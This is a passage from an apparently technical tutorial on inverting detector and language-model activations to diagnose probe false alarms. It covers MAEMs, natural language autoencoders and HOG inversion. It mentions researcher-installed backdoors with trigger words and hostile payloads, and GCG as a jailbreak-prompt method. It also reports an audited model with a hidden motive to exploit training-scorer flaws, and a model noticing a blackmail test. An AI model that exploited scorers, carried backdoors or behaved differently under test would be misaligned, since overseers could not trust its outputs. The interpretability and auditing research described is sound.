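| Faster R-CNN | 74.6 | 94.8 | 86.1 | 75.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | 69.4 | 86.3 | 94.3 | 69.3 |
| FCOS | 56.2 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 95.3 |

Each detector scored between 91.6 and 95.3 on its own generated images, so the search usually found an image that nearly matched the intended layout. Cao and Johnson attribute most of the shortfall to box positions, because the strictest part of the measure requires an overlap of 0.95.

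Detectors score far lower than this on photographs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Specific Zero-shot Quantization-Aware Training for Object Detection*, list 38.1 for a Mask R-CNN on COCO. This may not be the same version of the detector, but even the lowest score in the table, 52.7, is well above 38.1. The generated images evidently show objects in a form that is unusually easy to detect, whereas the photographs that cause errors tend to be hard.

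Cao and Johnson interpret the transfer scores as a measure of whether two detectors rely on similar cues. The score of 86.1 from Faster R-CNN to Mask R-CNN fits this, since the two are closely related. But Faster R-CNN scored only 59.4 on RetinaNet's images, while RetinaNet scored 74.6 on Faster R-CNN's. The similarity between two detectors is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this difference. Some detectors may produce clearer images, on which any other detector would score higher.

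The test also shows how loosely a box constrains an object's shape. When Cao and Johnson specified only labels and boxes, the outlines that Mask R-CNN drew on the images generated from it scored 26.8, compared with 85.1 when they specified the outlines too. Many shapes fit the same box, and nothing in the search favoured the one in the original photograph.

### Separate cues for labels and boxes

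Layout inversion can also match one part of the output at a time, as Cao and Johnson did with the final outputs, or heads, of Mask R-CNN. For a bird, matching only the label produced bird parts with no clear arrangement. Matching only the box produced a blob in the right place, with a rough body and beak. Matching only the outline produced a clear boundary but no eyes or feathers. They concluded that the label depends more on texture and other distinctive details, and the box more on overall structure and edges.

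They checked this with heat maps on real photographs. The maps for labels highlighted local features such as animals' heads and hair, while the maps for boxes highlighted boundaries and corners. The evidence consists of example pictures, and the settings may have exaggerated the difference between the two kinds of map. One method for the label maps had to select an area half the size of the object, so it could not have highlighted the whole animal. They also cropped the Grad-CAM maps for labels to the proposed region, which would have hidden any evidence from the surroundings.

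If the conclusion is right, a detector should make localisation errors when an object's surface is clear but its edges are not. For example, it might correctly label a dog in long grass but draw the box too small, or extend a car's box to include its shadow. When an object has a clear outline but an unusual surface, the detector should draw an accurate box but either choose the wrong label or give the label a score below the threshold and report nothing.

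### Context objects that nobody requested

A full layout inversion also suppresses unwanted detections, so Cao and Johnson ran a simpler search, a form of activation maximisation, to see what else a detector associates with an object. They chose a single anchor, one of the template boxes from which RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN make their predictions, and maximised its score for one category without constraining the predicted box or any other anchor.

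Other objects appeared in the images anyway, such as broccoli beside a carrot, a bed and a couch below a dog and a cat, and a potted plant near a couch. To count these, Cao and Johnson generated 1,000 images per category with the same anchor and different random starts. They ran the detector on each image and recorded every other category it found with a score above 0.5.

The patterns were consistent and often asymmetric. People appeared in more than 20% of the images generated for a bed, but beds rarely appeared in those generated for a person. This would be expected if the patterns came from the training photographs, since most photographs of people contain no bed. Positions were also consistent, with surfboards and boats tending to appear below people, and birds and umbrellas above them.

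Unlike a diffusion model, the simple prior used here could not have added broccoli, so the broccoli must have come from the detector. This is good evidence that the detector has learned which objects occur together. It is weaker evidence that co-occurrence matters much to its decisions, because the search makes any change that raises the score, however slightly, and many small changes can add up to a visible object. Cao and Johnson think detectors probably use this context for recognition, but they did not measure how much removing the broccoli would lower the carrot's score.

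A detector that relies on context should make both false alarms and misses. It could report a person above an empty surfboard in the sea because people usually appear with surfboards. It could also miss a couch in a field because nothing around it suggests a living room. *ContextShift* (2026) cites work in which changing only the background suppressed detections, which supports the prediction about misses. Its own benchmark changes the surroundings while preserving the object, and separates cases where the detector forms fewer candidates from those where it only becomes less confident. To test whether context caused a particular false alarm, an engineer would still have to alter the suspected cue in the photograph itself.

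### Texture and the size of the object

Cao and Johnson repeated the single-anchor search at five anchor sizes, from 32 by 32 to 512 by 512 pixels. Small objects had clear overall shapes and plenty of context, such as cars on roads or next to houses. Medium-sized objects had recognisable parts in sensible places, such as legs and faces on dogs, or wheels and windows on cars. The largest were mostly disconnected parts and texture, with little coherent context.

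They tested the role of texture on real photographs using masked style transfer, which repaints the inside of an object in the style of another image, disrupting its texture but leaving the background unchanged. They repainted every object in COCO's 2017 validation set and compared the outputs of RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN before and after. The predicted probability fell for objects of all sizes, but much more sharply for large ones. Overlap with the true box changed less and sometimes improved slightly, perhaps because the repainting sharpened the object's edges. This also supports the conclusion that labels and boxes depend on different cues, with measurements on a whole dataset rather than example pictures.

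The probability dropped slightly less for Faster R-CNN than for RetinaNet, which fits the clearer outlines in Faster R-CNN's layout inversions. However, the test does not show what the detectors use to detect small objects. The repainting preserved both the outline and the surroundings, so either could have kept the score up. Small objects also show little texture because they have few pixels, so repainting them removes less.

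For large objects, these results predict false alarms on surfaces that resemble a target's texture, such as a close-up of a striped rug reported as a zebra. They also predict misses when the object has an unusual surface, such as a bus covered in a printed advertisement. For small objects, a false alarm is more likely to come from an outline like the target's or a setting typical of the target. The false box at the market stall is 64 by 64 pixels, near the small end of the range. If the engineer's detector behaves like these two, the barrels' outline and the street around them are more likely causes than their surface.

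### Inversions of newer detectors

Cao and Johnson's four detectors date from 2015 to 2019. In 2025, Li and colleagues inverted newer detectors, including YOLO11 and a Mask R-CNN with a Swin transformer backbone. They wanted synthetic images for quantisation, which stores a network's numbers at lower precision to make the network smaller and faster. They did not use the images to explain errors.

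Their method uses the detector's ordinary training loss, which compares the network's raw outputs with labelled boxes before any post-processing. The gradient can therefore reach the pixels without pseudo-targets. For networks with batch normalisation, they also take a prior from the detector itself. These networks store the average and spread of each channel's activations during training, and the search penalises images whose activations have different statistics.

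The layout can also change during the search. The search starts with one box of random size, position and category. At regular intervals, the program runs the detector on the unfinished image, adds any confident detection that does not overlap an existing box, and removes boxes that the detector no longer finds, always keeping at least one. It then starts again from noise and generates a larger image with the final layout fixed. From single random boxes, this produced images of a person riding a horse and of three boats on water. With YOLOv5, the category frequencies came to resemble those in COCO, although the starting categories were equally likely.

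This suggests that newer detectors also store information about which objects occur together. But the procedure amplifies these patterns, because each object it adds becomes a target for the rest of the search. Li and colleagues did not test how much the added objects affected the original object's score. They found that layouts with several random boxes gave much worse images, so if the engineer requests an implausible layout and gets an unrecognisable image, the layout may be the cause.

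Most other work on inverting detectors also uses the generated images for training. *Data Free Knowledge Distillation for Object Detection* (2021) uses them to train a second detector without the original photographs. *IOR* (2024) generates objects from old categories so that a detector can learn new categories without forgetting the old ones. *Fetch and Forge* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2024) condenses a large dataset into a small synthetic one.

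The findings on separate heads, context and size therefore rest on older architectures. *Stranger Things* (2026) notes that reliance on context is well documented in those architectures but much less studied in newer detectors, such as DETR's successors and Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description. Features such as attention focused on the object and training on far more varied data might reduce this reliance, but the detectors' developers did not train or evaluate them with that in mind. An engineer with a newer detector can use the older findings to choose what to test first, but should repeat the single-anchor search and the repainting on her own model before relying on the findings.

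## Generating text that reproduces a language model's activations

In the language-model counterpart of the market stall example, a probe for cyberattack requests flagged the harmless question "Which ports does the scanner check by default?" The token scores were highest at "ports" and "scanner", but they do not show what the model represented at those words or why the probe responded to it. As with images, the engineer can look for other inputs that produce nearly the same activations. With a linear probe, she can also look for text whose activations match the probe's weights.

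### Inverting the activation or the probe's direction

The activation h at "scanner" encodes what the model represented at that point in that question. If the texts that reproduce h all read like network manuals, the model probably treated the question as routine administration. The probe's weights w form a vector of the same length as h, so the engineer can use the same search to find text whose activations point in the direction of w. This search, called activation maximisation, shows what the probe responds to in general.

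In the toy probe from the first section, h = (0.8, 0.3, 1.2) and w = (2, −1, 0.5) have a cosine of 0.56. A text whose activation points in exactly the same direction as w could have the activation (4, −2, 1), which scores 9.5 instead of 0.9 and is far from h. Such a text might have little in common with the question that caused the false alarm.

A text whose activation is close to h can still get a different score from the probe. Suppose two texts have the activations (0.9, 0.5, 1.2) and (0.6, 0.4, 1.2). Both are 0.22 away from h and have a cosine of 0.99 with it. The first scores 0.9, like the query case, but the second scores 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5. The score depends only on the part of the activation that lies along w, which may be a small part of the whole. The engineer therefore has to run the probe on each generated text as well as compare activations.

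### Why text needs different methods

A search can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but it can only change a token by replacing it with a different one. A language model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The search can use gradients to adjust these vectors, but the adjusted vectors usually fall between those of real tokens and don't correspond to any words. Replacing each one with the embedding of the nearest token can change the activations so that they no longer match the target.

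Trying every text is also impossible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^160 texts of 32 tokens. Practical methods therefore search existing text, use gradients only to suggest which tokens to swap, or train a language model to write candidate texts.

### Corpus search

Corpus search finds existing text instead of generating new text. The engineer runs the language model on a large collection of documents, compares the activation at every token with the target vector (either h or w), and keeps the passages that match best.

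De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, measured how well this works on Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model. They split 10 million tokens of English web text into overlapping 64-token windows and looked for the best match to activations from layer 42. They measured similarity by centred cosine, which is the cosine between two vectors after the model's average activation is subtracted from each. For example, if the average is (10, 0), the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98 because they share a large first component. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1.

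For 486 activations, the best window had an average centred cosine of 0.50 with a corpus of 1.25 million tokens and 0.57 with 10 million. Each doubling of the corpus added about 0.025. The windows are real passages, so they are easy to read, but a corpus may cover ports and scanners at length without a sentence that combines them as the query case does. The best window may then match only part of what the activation contains.

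The processor time per target depends on how many targets share a scan. One scan covered 512 activations at 6.3 seconds of processor time each, so a scan for a single query case would take nearly an hour. An engineer investigating many errors in the same model can use one scan for all of them.

### Discrete optimisation

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method originally developed to write prompts that defeat a model's safety training, starts from random tokens. At each step, it uses the gradient to estimate which token swaps would bring the activations closer to the target, runs the model on several hundred of the most promising candidates and keeps the best. A related method, EPO, also penalises text to which the language model assigns low probability.

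De Schamphelaere and colleagues used GCG and EPO to generate 32-token strings for 64 of their activations. GCG reached an average centred cosine of 0.39 and EPO 0.40, while corpus search reached 0.56 on the same activations. GCG took almost 5 minutes per activation and EPO more than 15. The model assigned GCG's strings about as low a probability as random tokens, so even a good match would have been hard to interpret.

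The comparison may understate how well these methods can perform, because both optimised the ordinary cosine but were scored on the centred one, and each ran from a single random start per activation. In an earlier test with directions as targets, GCG reached a higher cosine than the trained generator that De Schamphelaere and colleagues propose. That test used a different version of the generator, so it doesn't show which method is better for a probe's w, but discrete search may be more competitive for w than it was for h.

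### InversionView

*InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) trains a small language model, the decoder, to generate the candidate texts. The decoder receives an activation and learns to reproduce the text that produced it. A perfect decoder would return only the original text, so *InversionView* adds noise to the activation and samples less likely tokens more often than usual to get a variety of texts.

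They then apply a forward-pass check, running the original model on each generated text to see whether it matches the query activation. A text belongs to the preimage if the smallest distance between the query activation and the activation at any position in the text is at most a threshold ε. The check removes texts that don't match, so the decoder can't add false matches.

The check covers only texts that the decoder writes, and the decoder may miss others that match. A detail shared by all the texts that pass may therefore still come from the decoder, just as a detail shared by generated images may come from the image generator. In one task, Huang and colleagues looked for missed texts by listing the possible inputs. They also wrote counterexamples to their hypotheses by hand, and none were in the preimage.

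#### Following a count through a small model

The clearest example is a transformer with two layers that counts letters. It reads a string such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:" and should answer 8, the number of times "v" occurs before the bar. It was correct on 99.53% of test strings. For this task, the distance is

D(z, z_q) = ||z − z_q|| / ||z_q||

where z_q is the query activation and z the candidate's. If z_q = (3, 4) and z = (3.3, 4.4), the difference has length 0.5 and z_q has length 5, so D = 0.1. That is exactly the threshold Huang and colleagues used.

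Their query string contained three "g"s and asked for the number of "g"s. They inverted the activation at three points:

1. At the "g" after the bar, following the first layer's attention step, every sample in the preimage also asked about "g". The count was less definite, and some strings with four "g"s matched better than one with three.
2. After the next processing step in the same layer, only strings with three "g"s remained in the preimage. This step had moved the activations for different counts further apart.
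3. At the colon in the second layer, the matching strings still had a count of three, but they asked about "c", "m" and other letters. The model had passed on the count and mostly dropped the letter.

The third result is like generating several pictures and seeing which details change, but with text. It is stronger evidence than most of the image results because every sample passed a strict matching test. Huang and colleagues also confirmed the route causally by replacing the activations along it with those from a string that differed by one letter. This replacement accounted for the whole change in the model's answer.

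The conclusions still depend on ε. Huang and colleagues varied it until the samples in the preimage shared a coherent property, so a looser threshold might have included other counts at the second point. An engineer should set ε in advance or report how the result changes with ε.

They also tried the method on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For one component, all the matching texts had "Justin" as the person who should receive the object, as in the query. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 for a match. But they had trained the decoder on sentences of this kind, which are much less varied than the text a probe is applied to in a deployed system.

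### Maximally-Activating Example Metamodels

De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a more general generator, the Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel (MAEM). It is a copy of the language model under study, retrained to take a vector and write text whose activations point in the same direction. The vector can be an activation or any other direction in the same space. They trained one MAEM, for layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B, where each activation has 5,120 numbers.

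#### From a vector to a text

The MAEM's prompt contains a placeholder token. After the second of the network's blocks, the program adds the target vector v to the placeholder's activation r, rescaled to the same length as r:

r′ = r + ||r|| · v/||v||

If r = (3, 4), its length is 5. With v = (0, 2), the program scales v to the same length, which gives (0, 5), and adds it to r to get (3, 9). The original length of v makes no difference, so a probe direction gives the same result whether its weights are large or small.

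Without training, a copy of Qwen3.6-27B makes little use of the added vector, so De Schamphelaere and colleagues first trained it on 8 million pairs of vectors and the texts it should write for them. Half the vectors were ordinary activations, each paired with the 8 to 64 tokens that led up to it. The other half came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. Each direction, or feature, was paired with a passage from the corpus that activated it strongly.

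In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the MAEM writes eight texts for each vector. The original model, which stays fixed and does not receive the vector, reads each text, and the program calculates

s(v, x) = max cos(v, h_t(x))

where h_t(x) is the activation at token t of text x. During training, the maximum covers the last 16 tokens. If only three tokens are considered and their cosines are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, the score is 0.7. The program subtracts a small penalty for length and adjusts the MAEM to make texts with above-average rewards more likely. The 300 steps of this stage used about 4.9 million generated texts.

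InversionView's decoder learns only from the original text, so its training doesn't reward a different sentence that produces the same activation. The MAEM's reward depends on how closely the activations match, regardless of wording. Because the MAEM needs no original text, it also works for directions that no single text produced.

One token that strongly matches w is enough for a high reward, so a probe that averages its scores over the whole text may still give a MAEM text a low score. The engineer should compare the token scores as well as the final average.

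#### Matching held-out activations

In a test on 400 activations from documents outside the training data, a single MAEM text reached an average centred cosine of 0.80. The best of 64 texts reached 0.87, compared with 0.60 for the best window in a corpus of 10 million tokens. The table gives the results on the separate set of 486 activations, with GCG and EPO tested on 64 of them.

| Method | Centred cosine |
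|---|---|
| MAEM, one text | 0.76 |
| MAEM, best of 8 | 0.82 |
| MAEM, best of 64 | 0.85 |
| Corpus search, 10 million tokens | 0.57 |
| EPO | 0.40 |
| GCG | 0.39 |
| Untrained copy with the vector added, best of 8 | 0.19 |

Writing 64 texts took 3.4 seconds of processor time. The texts were also fluent. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, assigned them a slightly higher probability than the original passages, even though the second stage of training did not directly reward natural text.

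One of the passages came from a study of solar energy costs and ended with "the productive future R&D". The four best MAEM texts all described a technology's costs and ended with a phrase about promising future R&D. One was about solar electricity and another about offshore wind. By the rule for sets of generated images, the activation seems to encode the cost study and the phrase but not the particular technology. However, the cosines were 0.88 or 0.89, so the change of technology could account for part of the remaining mismatch.

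De Schamphelaere and colleagues also tested 21 languages, programming languages and kinds of mathematics that were absent from the MAEM's training data. The MAEM did better than a search of a corpus in the same language or subject on 12 of them and worse on 7, with 2 too close to call. Some texts with high cosines were in the wrong language, such as a Polish text for a Czech passage. An automatic classifier recognised only 60% of the MAEM's best texts for Czech activations as Czech, compared with 85% of the best corpus windows. If the engineer gets a foreign-language text for an English question, that is therefore not enough to conclude that the model represented the user as foreign.

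#### Directions related to probes

The paper's introduction lists a linear probe's weights among the directions that people want to interpret. None of the paper's experiments tested probe weights, but three used related directions.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai's baseline for deception is a difference-of-means direction. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built directions of the same kind, each from 48 texts that expressed a concept and 48 that did not. A language model judge saw eight MAEM texts for each direction and chose the concept from ten candidates. It was correct for 95.8% of 334 concepts found in ordinary text, compared with 61.4% when it saw the eight best windows from a corpus search. With one MAEM text, it was correct for 93.7%. The rates were lower for concepts in code (69.5%) and mathematics (42.1%).

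Many probes use logistic regression instead, and its weights can point in a different direction from the difference of means. Suppose the difference of means between two classes is (1, 0.5), and within each class the two numbers vary independently, with variances of 10 and 0.1. If the classes are normally distributed, logistic regression approaches the direction found by dividing each difference by the corresponding variance, which gives (0.1, 5). The cosine between the two directions is only 0.47. A good result on difference-of-means directions therefore doesn't guarantee one for a logistic-regression probe.

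The second related kind is a feature's encoder direction in a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder calculates v·h + b, as a linear probe does, and sets negative results to zero. For 512 features from a dictionary the MAEM had not seen, the best of eight texts activated the feature 89% of the time.

The third kind comes from backdoors that De Schamphelaere and colleagues installed in the model. Each backdoor was a small adapter with a read vector, which responds to a trigger such as "Norway", and a write vector, which makes the model produce a payload such as "rage, hate, destroy". Like a probe's weights, the read vector was trained to detect something, and it is multiplied with the model's activations to give a single score. With 32 ordinary words as triggers, 69% of the MAEM texts for the read vectors mentioned the trigger. Corpus search reached 49% on the 16 backdoors for which the researchers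 ran it in full. They tried each vector in both directions and kept the better result, so the percentages are upper limits. A probe's positive direction is known, so the engineer would not have to choose between directions.

#### What the MAEM failed to express

When the triggers were 16 three-digit codes such as 864, no MAEM text contained the right code, though many mentioned sums or equations. The backdoors worked, activating on 95.3% of new prompts with the right code and 4.5% of prompts with a similar one. If a cyberattack probe had learned to respond to one port number, a MAEM might similarly produce text about numbers without including that port number.

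For 6.5% of the 512 features, none of 64 generated texts activated the feature. Rare features and those that depend on position or format were the hardest to activate. With eight texts per feature, the MAEM failed on 29% of features for lists and tables but only 0.1% of those for topics. Training it further on the failed features made it worse overall. In one attempt, it learned to activate 26 more features but lost the ability to activate 304 others.

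Ordinary text can activate these features. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave another language model 16 passages that activated a feature, the new texts it wrote activated the feature 95% of the time. They suggest that the direction alone does not contain enough information about the context in which the feature activates. The engineer might therefore learn more about a probe that responds to formatting by giving a language model several inputs that the probe flagged.

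MAEM texts are also less varied than passages from a corpus, scoring 2.2 against 2.9 on a measure that estimates the number of distinct texts among eight. One feature responded to words for scientific discoveries in general, including "found", "revealed" and "detected". The strongest MAEM texts for it all said that an analysis had identified many known compounds, or something very similar. An engineer who read only those texts would think the feature was much narrower than it is.

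The forward-pass check was uninformative in one of the MAEM's most successful tests. For the write vectors of the 32 backdoors with word triggers, 85% of the MAEM's texts named the payload, against 2% of passages from the full corpus search. Yet on the 16 backdoors used to compare cosines, the best cosine between the texts and these vectors averaged only 0.066, about the same as the best corpus match to a random direction. The texts described the content of the vectors without reproducing their directions. A low cosine is therefore a reason to doubt that a text matches an activation, but the text may still contain information about the vector.

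### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation instead of writing an example that produces it. For the question about ports, it might write "technical question about network scanning, with the final noun naming a tool". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

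An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor predicts the activation from that description alone. It uses the model's layers up to the one the activation came from, followed by a learned linear step.

Training minimises the reconstruction error,

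||h − AR(z)||²

where z is the verbaliser's description of h and AR(z) is the activation that the reconstructor recovers from it. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. Nobody has to label the activations, but the quality of a description depends on another trained network. The MAEM's reward comes directly from the original model.

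The reconstruction error can be low even when the descriptions are unreadable, and some early runs produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train the verbaliser and reconstructor on summaries. To get these, they cut passages at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would need to know to continue them. During reinforcement learning, they also penalise the verbaliser for changing too much. When they later paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, the reconstructions were only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the text carried most of the information.

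The reported measure is the fraction of variance explained, which compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the reconstruction gives an error of 0.24, the fraction is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end, so even a good description leaves out a fifth or more of the variation.

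#### Results and errors

Claude Opus 4.6 plans a rhyme before writing it, according to one of the case studies. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model ended its line with "mouse" or "house", so the description had identified something that affected the output.

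In another test, a prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made the model choose odd numbers more often. This is better evidence than the rhyme test, because the edit didn't contain the answer it made more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave automated auditors a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had learned to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its training answers. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, while auditors without an NLA found it in less than 3%. The text from an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the scoring flaws, but the text from one for a later layer did not. For a probe,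 the engineer should therefore use an NLA trained on the layer that the probe reads.

The descriptions often contain false details. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, the NLA's description included a source that the text did not mention. Claims were more likely to be true if they concerned the general theme or recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Engineers can check claims about the input against the original text, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to verify. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it may add inferences that the activation doesn't contain.

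An NLA can also miss information in an activation. In a simulated blackmail scenario, the model sometimes wrote that it might be in a test, but descriptions of activations next to those words didn't mention a test. So if a description of the activation at "scanner" didn't mention hacking, the engineer could not conclude that the activation contained no information about hacking.

NLAs also require a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, and each description takes about 500 tokens to generate. They are practical for describing a few activations around a false alarm, but not for monitoring every token in a deployed system.

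### Examples compared with descriptions

De Schamphelaere and colleagues also tested an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B, which allows a comparison on the same model and layer. The first row of the table gives average centred cosines, and the other rows give percentages of correct answers.

| Task | MAEM | NLA | Corpus search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a held-out activation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Identifying the concept behind a difference-of-means direction | 95.8% | 92.8% | 61.4% |
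| Identifying the trait behind a trained persona direction | 83.7% | 85.7% | 51.3% |
| Naming a concept that a passage implies | 28.4% | 48.0% | 8.8% |
| Naming an unstated link in a factual question | 50.0% | 81.5% | 31.5% |
| Naming a topic from the prompt while the model writes about something else | 40.5% | 38.1% | 2.4% |
| Describing a feature well enough to predict when it is active (guessing gives 50%) | 68.0% | 66.8% | 81.0% |

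The first row favours the MAEM because it was trained on almost the same measure. Even an accurate description, such as "the final word introduces a noun", has different activations from the passage it describes. The NLA's training rewarded descriptions that its reconstructor could decode, but did not encourage the descriptions' own activations to match those of the passage.

In one example, the passage ended with the words "milk from different mothers contained". The four best MAEM texts had cosines of 0.87 or 0.88, but they were all about gut bacteria and did not mention milk. One NLA description mentioned women's milk, although its cosine was only 0.58. The NLA could have added milk because of the reference to mothers, but the activation may well have encoded it. An engineer who saw only the MAEM texts would probably have concluded that the activation did not encode milk.

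The differences between the MAEM and the NLA on the two kinds of direction are small enough to be due to chance. Both can apparently handle vectors that no single text produced, which makes them useful for probes. The MAEM texts were about a quarter as long as the NLA's, so they are quicker to read.

The NLA was most clearly ahead at naming things that the input only implied. In the factual questions, the model had to work out an intermediate answer, such as the country most famous for Carnival, before it could name the ocean on that country's coast. All eight NLA descriptions for this question named Brazil. Seven of the eight MAEM texts kept the form of the question but named Jamaica. The NLA still led when De Schamphelaere and colleagues cut its descriptions to 64 tokens, scoring 45.1% on the passages and 67.4% on the questions. On the passages, however, its lead was no longer clear when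 a language model, rather than a program that looked for the exact word, judged whether the texts named the concept.

The MAEM did better on some questions. One asked for the capital of the largest island nation, and seven of the MAEM's eight texts named Indonesia, while the NLA suggested Australia or New Zealand. The engineer could not have used the cosines to choose between these answers, because the texts from both methods had similar values. In the MAEM texts, the activation closest to the target was at the final word, "at". The activation at "Indonesia" had almost no similarity to the target, so the forward-pass check had confirmed the end of the sentence but not the country.

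The last row of the table reports a test in which another language model summarised the examples or descriptions for each feature, and a judge used the summary to predict which new passages would activate the feature. Corpus search did best. The judge recognised 71% of the activating passages using summaries of corpus passages, compared with 38% using summaries of MAEM texts. Corpus search had an advantage because the test passages came from a similar corpus, but a deployed probe is also likely to receive text of this kind. For the direction w, the engineer should therefore read some of the best corpus matches even if she has a MAEM.

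## Finding the cause of a false alarm

Once the engineer has a set of inputs that match the activations behind her false alarm, what they show can suggest a cause. Before relying on them, she should look at the photograph again, in case the detector found a real car and misplaced the box, or found one that the labeller had overlooked. She should also run every generated input through the original network and drop those whose activations are not close to the recorded ones. The remaining inputs usually fit one of these patterns:

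| What the matching inputs show | First suspect | Experiment that would confirm it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target | The features | A new classifier trained on the same activations still confuses such cases with real targets | Retrain or replace the layers that compute the features |
| What is really there | The decision rule, the labels or the threshold | A new classifier on the same activations separates them | Add similar non-targets to the training data, correct the labels or move the threshold |
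| A shared background or phrase | A learned shortcut | The score falls when she removes the shared element, and rises when she adds it to inputs without the target | Train on examples in which the element and the target occur separately |

### Running the experiments

The same experiment distinguishes the first two rows. The engineer collects 300 photographs of stalls with barrels and 300 of cars, runs them through the detector's unchanged network and stores one vector for each box. She trains a new classifier on 400 of the vectors and tests it on the other 200. If the classifier gets 52% right, barely better than guessing, it found no usable difference between the stalls and the cars in the features. If it gets 97% right, the features contained the difference and the detector failed to use it.

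The engineer should judge the classifier only by its result on the 200 held-out photographs. Each box at the stall has 8,192 numbers, and with that many, a linear classifier can almost always separate 400 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. If a linear classifier fails on the held-out photographs, the engineer should also try a small neural network, which can use differences that a linear one cannot.

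When the features are at fault, repeating the experiment at each stored layer shows where the difference disappears. She can then retrain the network from that layer upwards, or also give the final classifier features from an earlier layer.

When the features are sound, she still has to find out why the difference didn't prevent the false alarm. The nearest training examples may include barrels mislabelled "car", and she can correct those labels. If the training set has no market stalls, she can add some as hard negatives (non-targets that resemble the target) and retrain only the final classifier. The threshold is a plausible cause when the score is just above it and few real cars score in the same range. The stall scored 0.91 against a threshold of perhaps 0.5, so raising the threshold enough to remove this false alarm would also exclude every real car that scores below 0.91.

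To test a suspected shortcut, she edits the photograph. Suppose the matching images show various objects, but always under a striped awning. She paints out the awning in one copy and, as a control, an equally large piece of wall in another. If the score falls to 0.30 without the awning but stays at 0.89 without the wall, the awning contributed to this false alarm. To see whether awnings are a general problem, she adds them to 100 street photographs without cars and counts the new false alarms. Such shortcuts are plausible, since Cao and Johnson showed that detectors learn which objects occur together.

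In practice, a set of matching images will often be mixed, with perhaps twelve cars and eight pairs of barrels. The classifier experiment is then the better guide to the cause, because it does not depend on how anyone interprets a picture.

### Sea water detected as a car

The best-known diagnosis of a false alarm concerns the patch of sea water from the first section. The detector was the deformable parts model (DPM), which scores HOG templates for a whole object and for parts that can shift a little relative to it. Vondrick and colleagues inverted the patch's HOG vector with their paired dictionary. The inversion looks like a car, although the photograph contains nothing like one.

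They then inverted some of DPM's highest-scoring detections of people, chairs and cars in PASCAL photographs and asked readers to guess which were false alarms. All of them were, although every inversion looks like a correct detection. The original photographs, which they printed on a separate page, are hard to match to the labels. For example, the chair detector had responded to buses and the person detector to cherries.

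HOG's contrast rescaling helps explain this, because it makes faint edges as strong as clear ones. In a photograph of a man in a dark room, the background looks almost black, but the inversion shows the structure of the wall, a lamp post and a chair. The rescaling could turn ripples on water into strong outlines in the same way.

Vondrick and colleagues concluded that HOG caused these false alarms. They wrote that the errors would probably persist even with a better learning algorithm or more training data. They had seen the first pattern in the table and inferred the first cause. They did not retrain a classifier on the same features to confirm this, but they ran an experiment in which people took the classifier's place.

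### People in place of the classifier

The idea came from Parikh and Zitnick's earlier work on "human debugging", in which people take over part of a recognition system. If people who see only what the features contain make the same errors as the detector, the features are probably what limits the detector.

Vondrick and colleagues took windows that DPM had scored highly in the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, about 5,000 for each category. Around 20% contained the object, and the rest were false alarms. Online workers saw the inversion of each window's HOG features, at the resolution DPM used, and decided whether it showed the object. Twenty-five people judged each window, and its score was the fraction who saw the object. The researchers could then rank the windows by this score and compare the ranking with DPM's.

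Workers did as well as DPM on cars, slightly better on chairs and slightly worse on people. Cats seemed to leave the most room for improvement over DPM. When workers judged the original colour windows for chairs instead, they were almost perfect.

The chair result shows that the windows contained enough information to identify the objects, and that much of it was missing from the inversions. Vondrick and colleagues attributed the loss to HOG. They concluded that DPM was probably close to the best performance HOG allowed, though they thought some improvement was still possible. They recommended work on better features.

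### Whether more data or better learning would have helped

This conclusion treats people as an ideal learning algorithm for HOG features. But the workers saw only pictures made from the HOG vectors, and the dictionary loses some of the detail, more than the slow search with random triangles does. The inversions also get worse as the HOG template gets smaller, so people had less information about small objects. A classifier that works on the vector itself might use differences that the picture doesn't show.

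In the recognition study of the four inversion methods, people recognised almost twice as many cats from direct optimisation as from the paired dictionary, although both methods started from the same HOG vectors. Many of the failures with the dictionary must therefore have come from the pictures it produced rather than from the vectors.

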